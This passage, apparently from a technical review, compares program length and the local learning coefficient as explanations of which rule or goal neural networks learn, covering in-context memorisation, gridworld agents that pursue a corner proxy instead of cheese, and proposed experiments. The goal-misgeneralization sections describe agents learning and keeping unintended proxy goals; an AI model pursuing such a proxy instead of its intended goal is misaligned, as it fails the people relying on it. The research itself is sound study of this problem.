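Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treated training as a Bayesian choice between the same two predictors. They studied regression, a classification task, and a task of predicting balls drawn from an urn, with pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. In their model, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising after N training steps is

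η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_ridge^β).

ΔL is ridge regression's training loss minus the memorising predictor's. In the other two tasks, a different general rule replaces ridge regression. The two K terms are the predictors' lengths in bits, and α, β and γ are free parameters. The transformer's output should then be a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising predictor.

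To estimate K, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, removed the comments, and added any stored numbers it needs. For the memorising predictor, these include the whole table of tasks. They ran four standard compression programs on the result and used the size of the smallest output as the estimate. They left out PyTorch, the software library both predictors call.

They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and tested the model on the rest. They repeated this for 72 sets of conditions, with 11 training runs in each. In regression, the model's average R² for the transformers' predictions was 0.97. The average rank correlation for the urns was also 0.97, and the average agreement in classification was 0.92. This is a good fit for so few parameters, although the held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones.

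The model also predicts when the switch comes. Setting η to zero gives

N* = [ ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_ridge^β) / (γ ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 1/2, for example, doubling the complexity penalty quadruples the time to the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicted that this time should grow more than proportionally with the pool size. It did in the urn task, where they trained for up to 10 million steps, but the last two switches came later than predicted.

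The number of steps in Carroll and colleagues' experiments appears to grow more slowly than that, rising 5.7-fold as the pool grew eightfold, from 16 to 128 tasks. But their learning rate was still increasing at that stage of training. Measured by the sum of the learning rates up to each step, the rise is about 33-fold. A comparison of timing between the two groups therefore depends on how one measures training and defines the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues used the halfway point between the predictors, which comes later than the lowest error on new tasks.

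### What the good fit supports

The fit does not support a 2^(−K) prior. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β, leaving K itself as the penalty, their model penalised complexity far more than the transformers did. The fitted β also fell as they widened the transformer's layers, although neither program changes with the width. Part of the penalty therefore depends on the architecture, as λ does.

In three classification conditions, the transformers memorised small pools although the memorising and generalising programs had about the same length. Wurgaft and colleagues restored the fit by multiplying the generalising program's code length by five because, they argued, a transformer finds it easier to memorise a few items than to copy an answer from its input. In Carroll and colleagues' estimates, memorising is the simpler solution for small regression pools, so they could account for such a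 case without a correction.

The table of tasks raises a deeper problem, because a very short program may be able to reproduce it. At 32 bits per number, a pool of 4,096 regression tasks takes about a million bits, and a compression program can't shorten random digits by much. But software generated those digits. If it started from a known seed, one line of Python could set the seed and redraw the exact table, in a few hundred bits. The true program length of the memorising predictor therefore hardly grows with the pool size M, and a prior based on it would predict that M has almost no effect. A defender can reasonably reply that a transformer can't run a random-number generator, but that makes the architecture part of the language in which program length is measured.

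The fit supports a penalty that rises with pool size more slowly than the table's length does. Within one setting, the generalising program stays the same and the table grows in proportion to M, so the penalty is roughly a constant times M^β. An LLC that rose as the same power of M would fit just as well. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest improving their complexity measure with estimates of how many parameters a solution effectively uses, and cite the LLC as an example.

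### Comparing the two accounts

In both accounts, the model starts with the less complex solution and later switches to the more accurate one, and a larger pool delays the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the two formulas are similar, and that Carroll and colleagues offer only a qualitative analysis because nobody can estimate the λ of an idealised predictor.

Neither account in its plain form gets the timing right. With M = 64, ridge regression can't determine eight unknown numbers from fewer than eight examples, so its squared errors add up to at least 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 on average over a sequence. The memorising predictor usually identifies the task after two or three examples, and its squared errors add up to roughly 15. With noise of variance 0.125, this difference gives about 80 nats of evidence per sequence. A table of 64 tasks takes about 16,000 bits, or 11,000 nats, so a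 learner with a program-length prior would switch to memorising after about 140 sequences, which is less than the 1,024 used in a single training step.

The switch predicted from the learning coefficient can be later, but it is still too early. The gap in λ is at most 1.3 million, half the number of weights. Even with a gap that large, the crossover formula predicts a switch after about 200,000 sequences, or 200 steps, but the network began to leave ridge regression at step 9,200. The terms that the formula omits can't plausibly explain the delay, because by step 9,200 they would have to outweigh about 300 nats of evidence per weight.

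Gradient descent thus responds to the evidence far more slowly than a Bayesian learner would. Wurgaft and colleagues accounted for this in their model with γ and α, and found that without α, memorisation came much too early. Carroll and colleagues propose that some principle similar to the free energy formula, but not yet known, governs training. They don't claim that the formula itself gives the number of training steps.

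The accounts still differ on the period before the switch. Under program length, ridge regression's lead should only shrink, while under the learning coefficient it should grow before it shrinks. Early checkpoints should show which happens, but an untrained network resembles neither predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore exclude the earliest part of training, because their model would otherwise imply that an untrained network generalises perfectly.

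Both formulas also imply that networks trained on any finite pool will eventually memorise. Carroll and colleagues do not establish why their networks trained on large pools never moved away from ridge regression, but they suggest limited capacity, too little training or a loss of flexibility late in training as possible reasons. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on large pools were still moving towards the memorising predictor, relative to the generalising one, when training ended.

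### Speed, capacity and the shape of the pool

Two studies from 2026 change the timing of the switch in ways that neither measure predicts. Neither study estimates λ or program length.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) replaced regression tasks with Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains in the pool, their transformers memorised the chains without first learning the best general rule. With more, they learned the general rule and could lose it later. Near the boundary, some networks found the general rule early and others never did, although they differed only in their random seed.

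They then slowed the learning of the general rule by scaling down the gradient for one part of the attention mechanism, which roughly doubled the boundary. This scaling doesn't change the loss at any weight setting, so it can't change λ, and it doesn't change the length of any program. Which solution came first therefore depended on how fast each was learned, as in Song and Ye's explanation of grokking.

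For larger pools, Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general rule lasted. The time grew as the inverse square of the gap between the pool size and a limit of about 7,000 chains, so going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 would quadruple it. They expect the network never to memorise pools above this limit, which they link to how many chains it can store and retrieve. Neither formula contains such a limit, though assuming that the network can't represent the memorising solution would add one.

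Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether there are two competing solutions. They analysed kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and has a single best fit for any dataset. As the data grow, it learns terms of higher and higher degree in the inputs. The terms up to degree three come close to ridge regression, and later terms add the details of the particular pool. The learner generalises and then memorises on its way to one solution. If transformers behave similarly, comparing the λ of two separate minima is the wrong way to describe the switch.

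The same theory predicts that memorising depends on how far the pool of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. In one test, a network with fixed random features learned from only four tasks of three numbers each, chosen so that the pool had a mean of zero and an equal spread in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not memorised the four after a billion samples, although a table of their 12 numbers takes only about 400 bits.

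Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks and changed the pool's kurtosis, a fourth-order statistic that measures one kind of departure from a Gaussian shape. With ordinary random draws, the network generalised and then memorised. Reducing the kurtosis to 30% delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the network generalising throughout training. Small differences between the pools' memorising predictors did not explain the delay.

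This result is evidence against program length as the cause of the timing. All the tables contain 256 tasks, so they compress to about the same size. The pools with reduced kurtosis were also symmetric. If the researchers made them symmetric by pairing each task with its negative, half of each of those tables is redundant, so the networks with the shorter programs memorised later. The learning coefficient could still explain the delay, but only if the memorising solution has a higher λ for the symmetric pools.

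*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in a classification task, the temporary strategy emerged with help from the strategy that later replaced it. Both formulas score the two solutions separately, so neither has a term for this effect.

### A measurement on the same networks

Estimating λ for Turnbull and Simon's transformers would separate the two accounts better than testing another range of pool sizes, because both penalties are supposed to rise with M. Their pools keep M fixed while the time of the switch changes. A network that never memorises has no memorising solution to measure, so researchers could train one copy of it to imitate the memorising predictor's outputs directly and another to imitate ridge regression. They could then estimate the LLC of both copies on sequences from the same pool, and check that the ridge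 copy stays near its starting point during sampling.

If the gap in λ is larger for the pools where memorising came later, the learning coefficient explains a delay that program length does not. If the gap is the same for every pool, neither measure explains the delay, and the order in which gradient descent learns the terms is the better explanation.

A second pool design would change program length but keep the number of tasks and their Gaussian distribution. In a pool of 128 tasks, the last 64 could be a fixed rotation of the first 64. A program would need to store only 64 tasks and the rotation, which takes as much space as eight more tasks, so its task table would shrink by 44%. Wurgaft and colleagues' model, with α, β and γ fixed at their values from ordinary pools, would predict an earlier switch. The learning coefficient would predict this only if the rotation also lowered the estimated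 λ of the memorising network.

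## A gridworld agent with a proxy goal

The networks that classified parentheses, added numbers or fitted regressions had no goals in the ordinary sense. Elliott and colleagues studied a case closer to the mouse and the cheese in work they released in January 2026 and revised that November. They estimated learning coefficients while an agent learned to find cheese in an empty room. For much of training, the agent headed for a corner instead.

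### From loss to regret

An agent has no list of correct answers, so Elliott and colleagues replace loss with regret,

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the average return of an agent with weights w and R_max is the best achievable average. If the best policy earns 0.86 and the agent earns 0.49, its regret is 0.37.

They turn regret into evidence by treating cost as a negative log-probability, so an attempt that falls short of the best return by g has likelihood e^(−g). The attempts come from earlier versions of the agent, whereas the posterior has to judge every possible setting of the weights. They therefore reweight each attempt τ:

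Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [ q_w(τᵢ) / q_{wᵢ}(τᵢ) ] g(τᵢ).

Here q_w(τ) is the probability that an agent with weights w makes attempt τ, and wᵢ are the weights of the agent that made it. An attempt counts double for a candidate w that was twice as likely as wᵢ to make it. The posterior is proportional to exp(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w), and the free energy near a solution w₀ is again n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n to leading order. A low λ now means that many nearby weight settings have almost the same regret.

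The theorem requires that no attempt ever beats the best achievable average. A room without chance events meets this condition, but a game that pays 1 or 0 on a coin toss does not, because a lucky attempt has a regret of −0.5. Two other assumptions fit the experiment less well. The policy must depend on the weights through smooth (analytic) functions, but the network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. Some setting of the weights must also reach zero regret, but a network that turns scores into probabilities with a softmax always leaves a small chance of a wrong move, so its regret can only approach zero.

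### Three stages and three programs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built a gridworld version of the cheese maze, with the corner at the top left, for *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Elliott and colleagues removed its inner walls, leaving a room of 11 by 11 squares. The mouse and the cheese can be placed in 121 × 120 = 14,520 ways, few enough to compute the regret exactly. Reaching the cheese in T steps gives a reward of γ^(T−1), so shorter paths give a higher reward when the discount rate γ is below 1. The cheese lies on a random square with probability α, the mixing parameter, and in the corner otherwise.

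The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers. It learns by plain REINFORCE, which makes moves more likely when reward follows them. Each update uses 9,600 attempts, and a full run has 8,138 updates.

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, most agents passed through three stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. Next they headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally they went straight to the cheese. The changes between stages were fairly abrupt.

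Each policy can be written as a line of Python, with x and y for the mouse's column and row, counted from the top left, and cx and cy for the cheese's:

```
choice([UP, LEFT])
LEFT if y == 0 or y == cy and x > cx else UP
UP if y > cy else DOWN if y < cy else LEFT if x > cx else RIGHT
```

The table compares these lengths with the average LLC estimates from 25 agents. The regrets are for exact versions of the three policies.

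| Policy | Regret | Program length | Mean LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift up and left | 0.51 | 18 characters, 144 bits | 28.4 (5.7) |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if possible | 0.37 | 44 characters, 352 bits | 126.2 (47.0) |
| Go to the cheese | 0 | 63 characters, 504 bits | 328.7 (85.2) |

Elliott and colleagues predicted that regret would fall as the LLC rose, and it did. But program length in Python ranks the policies in the same order, so the result fits both measures.

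Another language could change the ranking. If the language had a built-in instruction to step towards a given square, the last policy would be "step towards the cheese". The middle policy would need that instruction, a second one for the corner, and a test to choose between them. A program-length learner would then never select the middle policy, because it would be the longest of the three and is also worse than the last.

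### How far to trust the estimates

In every run, the LLC estimate fell gradually during the last stage, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. The program for "go to the cheese" stays the same length, so this fall is the only sign in the experiment that the LLC and description length diverge. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to gradient descent settling on a simpler representation of the same policy. Shrinking weights might explain similar falls in modular arithmetic, but they can't explain this one, because the overall size of the weights grew throughout training.

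An agent's growing confidence in its moves could lower its local learning coefficient (LLC) estimate, even if the network represents the policy in the same way as before. Suppose the right move's score leads a wrong move's by 4, which gives the wrong move a probability of 1.8%. A disturbance of the weights that cuts the lead by 2 raises this to 11.9%. If the lead is 8, the same disturbance raises it only from 0.03% to 0.25%. The LLC estimate falls because disturbing the weights of a more confident agent does less harm.

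The size of the estimates is also a problem. The sampler multiplies the average rise in regret by 1,000, so an estimate of 328.7 means that the disturbed networks had about 0.33 more regret than the trained one, which is nearly as bad as going back to the corner policy. The exponent λ describes disturbances that barely raise regret, and these raise it far more. A policy that already has high regret also has less room to get worse, which would push the estimates towards the order in the table. Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the LLC was just a linear function of regret (p = 0.0001), but regret could still affect the estimates nonlinearly.

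The most relevant comparison for proxy goals is at α = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner. Agents trained this way learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese placed elsewhere. Both goals have zero regret at α = 0, so the learning coefficient predicts that the odds will increasingly favour whichever has the lower λ. Elliott and colleagues took agents trained at other values of α and estimated their LLCs using only rooms with the cheese in the corner. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when an agent switched from the corner to the cheese, even though the agent's regret in those rooms was zero before and after. However, the estimates varied too much within and between runs to establish which goal has the lower λ.

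### When agents skip the corner stage

Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and γ (0.97 to 0.99). At some combinations, agents went directly from drifting to seeking the cheese, without adopting the corner policy in between. A trade-off between regret and complexity can account for this. The corner policy is preferred at some point only if it overtakes drifting before the cheese policy overtakes both. This requires the drop in regret from drifting to the corner policy, divided by the drop from the corner policy to the cheese policy, to be larger than the corresponding ratio of rises in complexity.

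The drops in regret follow from the rules of the room. These are the six combinations with the lowest ratios:

| α | γ | First drop in regret ÷ second | Corner stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.32 | never seen |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.34 | never seen |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.35 | sometimes skipped |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.36 | no skipping reported |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.37 | no skipping reported |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.37 | all three stages in 23 of 25 agents |

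The ratio puts the combinations in the right order, which is good evidence for a trade-off of this kind. It also implies that the first rise in complexity is about 0.35 times the second, whereas the LLC estimates give 0.48 and the Python programs give 1.37. Taken literally, both measures predict that agents would skip the corner stage in all six rows. The LLC figure is closer to 0.35, but program length could also come closer in a different programming language.

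The timing of the first switch fits neither measure. A simple formula predicts the number of updates before the corner stage to within about 9%:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the corner stage from about 850 updates to about 1,060. The corner policy's advantage over drifting is larger at α = 0.7, because it also finds cheese on its way to the corner. Both crossover formulas therefore predict that the switch comes about a quarter earlier at α = 0.7, but it came about a quarter later.

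### Does a simpler policy screen off the best one?

Elliott and colleagues suggest that when training has not reached the optimal policy, a simpler policy may be "screening" it because the simpler one is the better choice for a Bayesian learner with that amount of data. The usual explanations are a weak optimiser or too little computing power. By the crossover formula, the screening lasts as long as n / log n is below the gap in λ divided by the gap in regret. This matters for AI alignment because the simpler policy could be misaligned and still win for a principled reason. They call goal misgeneralization arguably an example, and point to an agent that was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates.

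Their own measurements do not support screening in that case. The LLC gap is about 202 and the regret gap is 0.37, so the crossover comes at about 4,600 attempts, less than half the number in the first update. By update 2,000 the agent had made 19.2 million attempts, and screening would need a gap in λ of about 430,000. The network has about 197,000 weights, so λ can be at most half that number. The program-length gap of 152 bits implies an even earlier crossover, after about 280 attempts.

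A defender could reply that the conversion rate between regret and log-probability is a matter of choice. Dividing regret by about 2,100 would move the switch to update 2,000. But nothing in the theory justifies that number. No single conversion rate would correct the effect of α on the first switch either, because it would delay the switch by a similar factor at every α.

A simpler explanation is that REINFORCE learns only from moves the agent makes, and an agent in the corner stage almost never moves right or down, so it rarely discovers that those moves can earn reward. This also suggests that the corner policy isn't a true local minimum of regret, though the free energy formula requires one. A mouse standing just to the left of the cheese would do better with any increase in its probability of moving right, but it improves slowly because it so rarely tries that move.

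So the experiment supports the weaker claim that agents can learn a simple proxy first and keep it for a long time. It doesn't establish that the proxy was the better choice in the Bayesian sense, given the data. More exploration could help an agent that is only slow to move past the proxy, but overcoming a Bayesian preference for it would take more data or a larger gap in regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both of those remedies in their mazes. They varied the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents pursued the corner until about 10% of levels separated it from the cheese. They also let an adversary choose training levels on which the agent had high estimated regret. Agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1% of the original levels separated the two, and the strongest version of this method worked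 at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

Longer training helped less. In a second maze, the proxy was a dish that usually lay under the cheese. When 0.1% of levels separated the two goals, ordinary agents gradually switched to the cheese after 200 million steps. At lower shares, they still did worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps. Both measures predict a later switch when separating levels are rarer, because the average gap in regret is smaller, but so does any account in which an agent needs enough corrective experience. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure λ or program length.

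### Which proxy wins

The dish maze allows a cleaner test, since "go to the cheese" and "go to the dish" are equally short programs. The agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, and several identical ones for the dish. With one dish grid, ordinary agents were fairly robust even when levels that separate the two goals were rare. Extra copies of the dish grid made them much more likely to pursue the dish, and the main experiments used six.

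A fixed program-length prior does not predict this, since copying an input doesn't shorten the instruction to follow it. The learning coefficient doesn't obviously explain it either. When the cheese always lies on the dish, all seven grids are identical, and only the sum of the weights attached to them affects the first layer's output. Networks that rely on the cheese and networks that rely on the dish then belong to one continuous family with the same regret, so there is no reason to expect λ to differ between them. Gradient descent explains the result directly, because weights attached to identical inputs receive identical updates, and six-sevenths of what the first layer learns about the target's position is therefore attached to the dish.

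Langosco and colleagues found a different complication in CoinRun, a platform game with the coin at the right-hand end. Their agent had a policy that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. To find out what each had learned, they made the end wall passable. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. In a separate check on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no clear difference to the critic's estimate.

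The policy had therefore learned "move right", while the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, even though they shared most of their layers. "Move right" is a very short program for choosing moves, but it doesn't help estimate how soon a reward will come, which requires information about the distance to the end. A prediction about the simplest goal or about λ has to specify which output it concerns, because the two outputs have different training objectives.

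Frequent rewards can also favour a proxy. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. One explanation they offer is that collecting keys succeeds more often than opening chests and so is easier to learn. This explanation concerns the speed of learning, which neither the learning coefficient nor description length measures.

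Even the choice between colour and shape has varied between experiments. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line followed colour, but Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, then offered each agent many pairs of objects. If colour is the shorter description in some fixed language, it should be shorter in both experiments. The learning coefficient could differ between the experiments because the images and networks differed, but nobody has estimated it for either.

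Brown and Young also trained most of their agents on two goals in succession. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change an agent's final preferences substantially. A Bayesian learner that gives equal weight to all its data would reach the same posterior in either order, whether its prior favours short programs or is smooth over the network's weights, so neither version accounts for the effect of training order on these agents' goals.

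## How to run an experiment that would decide

The experiments so far leave three explanations for which rule or goal a network learns. It may learn the rule with the shorter program, the rule with the lower learning coefficient, or the rule that gradient descent reaches most easily. Ease of reaching can explain almost any result in hindsight, so the designs below define the easier rule as the one that fresh networks learn in fewer updates when the training data separate the two rules. Nobody has run the three experiments proposed here, and each requires researchers to write down every prediction before the deciding runs.

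### Proposal: a sample-size sweep on parentheses

The three-layer networks that Wang and Murfet trained on the original strings did not all learn the same rule, so the share that learns the nested rule could rise or fall. The sweep would train such networks on 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 distinct strings and measure whether that share changes. Every network would process a million examples, which means five passes through the largest set and 500 through the smallest. Since n in the free energy formula could mean either distinct strings or examples processed, a second series would keep all 200,000 strings and raise the number of passes from 5 to 50. Defenders of the learning coefficient would have to choose one meaning of n beforehand.

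To classify a network, researchers test it separately on left-out strings that begin with "(" and with ")". A network that rejects at least 90% of both groups counts as nested, one that accepts at least 90% of both groups counts as equal-count, and any other network counts as neither. Each network should also reach 99% accuracy on new strings of the training kind, because one that has only memorised its 2,000 training strings has learned neither rule. If many networks fail this check, the smallest training set is too small, and dropping them could bias the shares.

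The number of runs depends on how small a change the experiment has to detect. Suppose 31% of networks learn the nested rule at one size and 50% at another. (Wang and Murfet's mean scores were 0.310 and 0.497, but those average the networks' accuracies and are not shares of networks.) For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each size needs about

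(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.31 × 0.69 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.31)² ≈ 101 runs.

The formula assumes independent runs. Wang and Murfet combined 10 initialisations with 10 data orders, so 10 runs shared each initialisation. If the outcomes of runs that share an initialisation were correlated at 0.2, the 100 runs would carry as much information as about 36 independent ones. Each run should therefore have its own initialisation and data order. If a third of the networks fall into neither class, researchers need 150 runs to get 100 usable ones.

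A change from 31% to 50% multiplies the odds by 2.2. A gap in λ of only 0.17 would produce that change over a hundredfold range of n. A gap of 1/2, the amount one constrained weight contributes, would raise the share from 31% to 82% or cut it to 4% over the same range.

The losses also have to match closely. At 200,000 strings, a loss difference of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per string changes the odds by about 10%. Real networks are unlikely to match that well, so the sweep needs its middle size to distinguish a difference in loss from a difference in λ.

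| Account | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | The share is the same at every size | The odds change by the same factor at each tenfold step |
| Learning coefficient | Each tenfold step multiplies the odds by 10^Δλ | The share stays flat although the estimated gap is stable and at least 1/2 |
| Ease of reaching | The rule that networks learn faster wins at every size | The slower rule wins in most runs |

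A flat share could be explained either by program length or by how easily training reaches a goal. Repeating the runs at the largest size with half and double the learning rate would help separate these two explanations, because neither prior depends on the learning rate.

### Proposal: a gridworld where the measures disagree

The most direct test uses two goals where the one with the shorter program has the higher learning coefficient. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner are a poor pair for this test because the order of their program lengths depends on the language the programs are written in, and nobody has established which goal has the lower local learning coefficient (LLC) on fully ambiguous levels.

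A better pair could use a room with two doors and a row of eight lamps. Under the whole-row rule, the reward is behind the left door if an even number of the eight lamps are lit, and behind the right door otherwise. The two-lamp rule applies the same test to lamps 3 and 6 only. In the ambiguous levels, an even number of the other six lamps are lit, which is true of 128 of the 256 possible patterns. The two rules put the reward behind the same door in all of these patterns and behind opposite doors in the 128 withheld ones.

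The whole-row rule has the shorter program in the two small languages described below, because it needs no list of lamps. It probably also has the higher learning coefficient, since a network without loops has to combine eight inputs instead of two, but only a measurement can confirm that. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train agents on all 256 patterns, rewarding the whole-row rule for half of the agents and the two-lamp rule for the others.
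2. Estimate the LLC of every agent on the 128 ambiguous patterns.
3. Record what each account predicts, and discard the pair if the two measures agree.
4. Train 20 fresh agents on the ambiguous patterns alone and test them on the withheld ones.

In step 2, researchers estimate the LLC on data that differ from the agent's training data. Elliott and colleagues justify this in their gridworld as long as the cheese is sometimes in the corner and sometimes elsewhere, because the set of optimal weights is then always the same. Their argument does not cover fully ambiguous levels, where more policies are optimal and a path of zero regret may connect the two goals. The sampler could follow that path and change the agent's goal during the estimation. Researchers should therefore test every sampled agent on the withheld patterns, without using the results to guide the sampling, and report how many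 agents kept their goal.

Learning-coefficient estimates are also imprecise. Elliott and colleagues' estimates for cheese-seeking agents had a standard deviation of 85. At that spread, detecting a gap of 50 between two goals takes about 46 agents per goal, a gap of 10 takes about 1,140, and a gap of 1 takes about 114,000. Yet after a million attempts, even a gap of 1 would give odds of a million to 1 in favor of one goal. The experiment can therefore use only pairs of goals with large gaps, for which the learning coefficient predicts that nearly all agents will learn the same goal.

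| Account | Prediction for fresh agents | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | Most follow the whole-row rule (about 94% for a 4-bit advantage) | Most follow the two-lamp rule |
| Learning coefficient | Nearly all follow the two-lamp rule | A substantial minority follow the whole-row rule |
| Ease of reaching | Most follow whichever rule agents learned faster in step 1 | Most follow the slower rule |

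Agents will probably learn the two-lamp rule faster, so if more of them end up following it, the cause could be either its learning coefficient or how easily training reaches it. An extra arm could borrow the "ungrokking" design of Varma and colleagues. Researchers would take agents that already follow each rule, continue training them on the ambiguous patterns alone, and count how many switch in each direction. Switches mainly towards the two-lamp rule would indicate a preference that does not depend on which rule the agents learned first. If no agent switches, the arm is uninformative, because a barrier between the solutions could prevent switching whichever rule has the higher posterior probability.

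One pair of goals can't settle a general claim, however many agents researchers train on it. With 12 different pairs, a measure no better than a coin toss would correctly predict which goal most agents learn in 10 or more pairs only 1.9% of the time. Computing time is therefore better used on more pairs than on hundreds of runs of one pair.

### Proposal: one rule with a single or a double safeguard

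The remaining design keeps the rule fixed and varies only how the network implements it. A small network must learn to ignore 20 irrelevant inputs. Each input passes through three gates in series, which let through fractions w, w and 1 − w of the signal, so the input's coefficient is w²(1 − w). The input is ignored at w = 1, where one gate is shut, and at w = 0, where two are. With two gates shut, a small error e in the weight leaks only about e² of the signal. The redundant gate lowers the input's contribution to λ from 1/2 to 1/4, as in the one-weight example given earlier.

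With a loss of w⁴(1 − w)² and a flat prior, direct integration puts about 76% of the posterior in the redundant form at n = 100 and about 91% at n = 10,000. Each input is a separate choice, so five runs provide 100 choices. About 92 choices at each sample size are enough to distinguish these shares with 80% power.

A program-length prior over rules does not predict that the share will change with n, because "ignore this input" is the same rule in both forms. Under plain gradient descent, the share depends on the starting weights rather than on n. The loss has a peak at w = 2/3, so weights that start between 0 and 2/3 move to 0 and larger ones move to 1. If the starting weights are spread evenly from 0 to 4/3, half end in each form at every n.

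The main reason to run the experiment is to test SGD with noisy labels, whose outcome is harder to predict. Near a solution, the random part of each update is proportional to the slope of the coefficient, 2w − 3w², which is −1 at w = 1 and 0 at w = 0. A high learning rate could therefore move weights out of the single-gate form but rarely out of the redundant one, and the redundant form's share could approach 100% instead of 91%. That would show that SGD's preference for degenerate solutions differs from the posterior's. A share that stayed at one half across learning rates and sample sizes would refute the learning coefficient as a guide to SGD in this network. If the share rose with n regardless of the starting weights, that would refute ease of reaching as the explanation.

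### Estimating the learning coefficient

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back towards the trained weights w₀, and adds random noise:

w ← w − (η/2) [ nβ ∇Lₙ(w) + γ (w − w₀) ] + √η × noise.

The experimenter chooses the step size η, the inverse temperature nβ and the localisation strength γ. All three affect the estimate. Suppose the loss rises as ½μu² in some direction u. The direction adds 1/2 to λ for any positive curvature μ, but by a formula in Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, even a perfect sampler returns

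½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

For the parentheses networks, Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500. At those settings, the estimate of λ is 0.14 for the loss w² and 0.49 for the loss 100w², although the true value is 1/2 for both. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relation between γ and the estimate for a single trained network, and advises using the same settings throughout a comparison. This is necessary but not sufficient, since w² and 100w² get different estimates at identical settings. Raising nβ to 10,000 brings both estimates above 0.48. A gap between the estimates for two goals is therefore convincing only if it persists as nβ increases.

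Large networks may have no sampler settings that work. Ji and colleagues sampled around checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. At standard settings with a small step size, the sampler moved the weights by about three times their typical size, and every chain left the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. The sampler also trained the model on its small batch of data, so the loss fell below its starting value and most estimates of λ were negative, although λ itself can never be negative. Localisation strong enough to hold the chains in place overwhelmed the loss, so the samples reflected only the prior.

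Ji and colleagues instead restricted the draws to an explicit region and compared each estimate with the value predicted from curvature alone. In the smallest region the two agreed to within 1.2%, so the estimate there contained almost no information about higher-order degeneracy. These results are a reason to run the proposed experiments on very small networks.

The wrong step size causes errors that can be hard to notice. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose λ is known exactly. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate. On a small language model, SGLD could also return plausible but wrong values without warning. RMSProp-SGLD, a version that adapts the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range, and its failures were obvious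 when the steps were too large.

In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests, SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions and was accurate at ordinary ones, while RMSProp-SGLD overestimated λ at ordinary ones. Either error can widen the estimated gap between a more degenerate solution and a less degenerate one. When comparing two goals, the order of their estimates is therefore more reliable than the difference between them, but the sample-size sweep depends on the difference.

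In reinforcement learning, regret also can't rise much above that of a random policy. Elliott and colleagues list three signs of bad sampling settings: the sampled agents often outperform the trained one, they do about as badly as an untrained agent, or they stay so close to the trained agent that noise hides the difference in regret.

Before measuring any goal, researchers can check a sampler against known answers:

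- Simple losses such as u² and u²v², which *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses for calibration. Both have λ = 1/2, but with weights between −1 and 1 and nβ = 10,000, a perfect sampler would return only about 0.41 for u²v², because of the logarithm in its volume.
- Deep linear networks of similar size to the task network. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) narrowed its sampler settings in this way, with step sizes that ranged over five powers of ten and localisation strengths over eight.
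- A sampler that can reject bad steps. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that SGLD agreed with such a method on a small network, and Lau and colleagues suggest that a low acceptance rate may indicate a poor estimate.
- A known addition to the task network itself. If researchers attach ten independent weights, each with a squared loss, the estimate should rise by 5.

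The last check is a new suggestion. It tests the sampler on the network being studied, which a test on a deep linear network cannot do.

### Measuring program length

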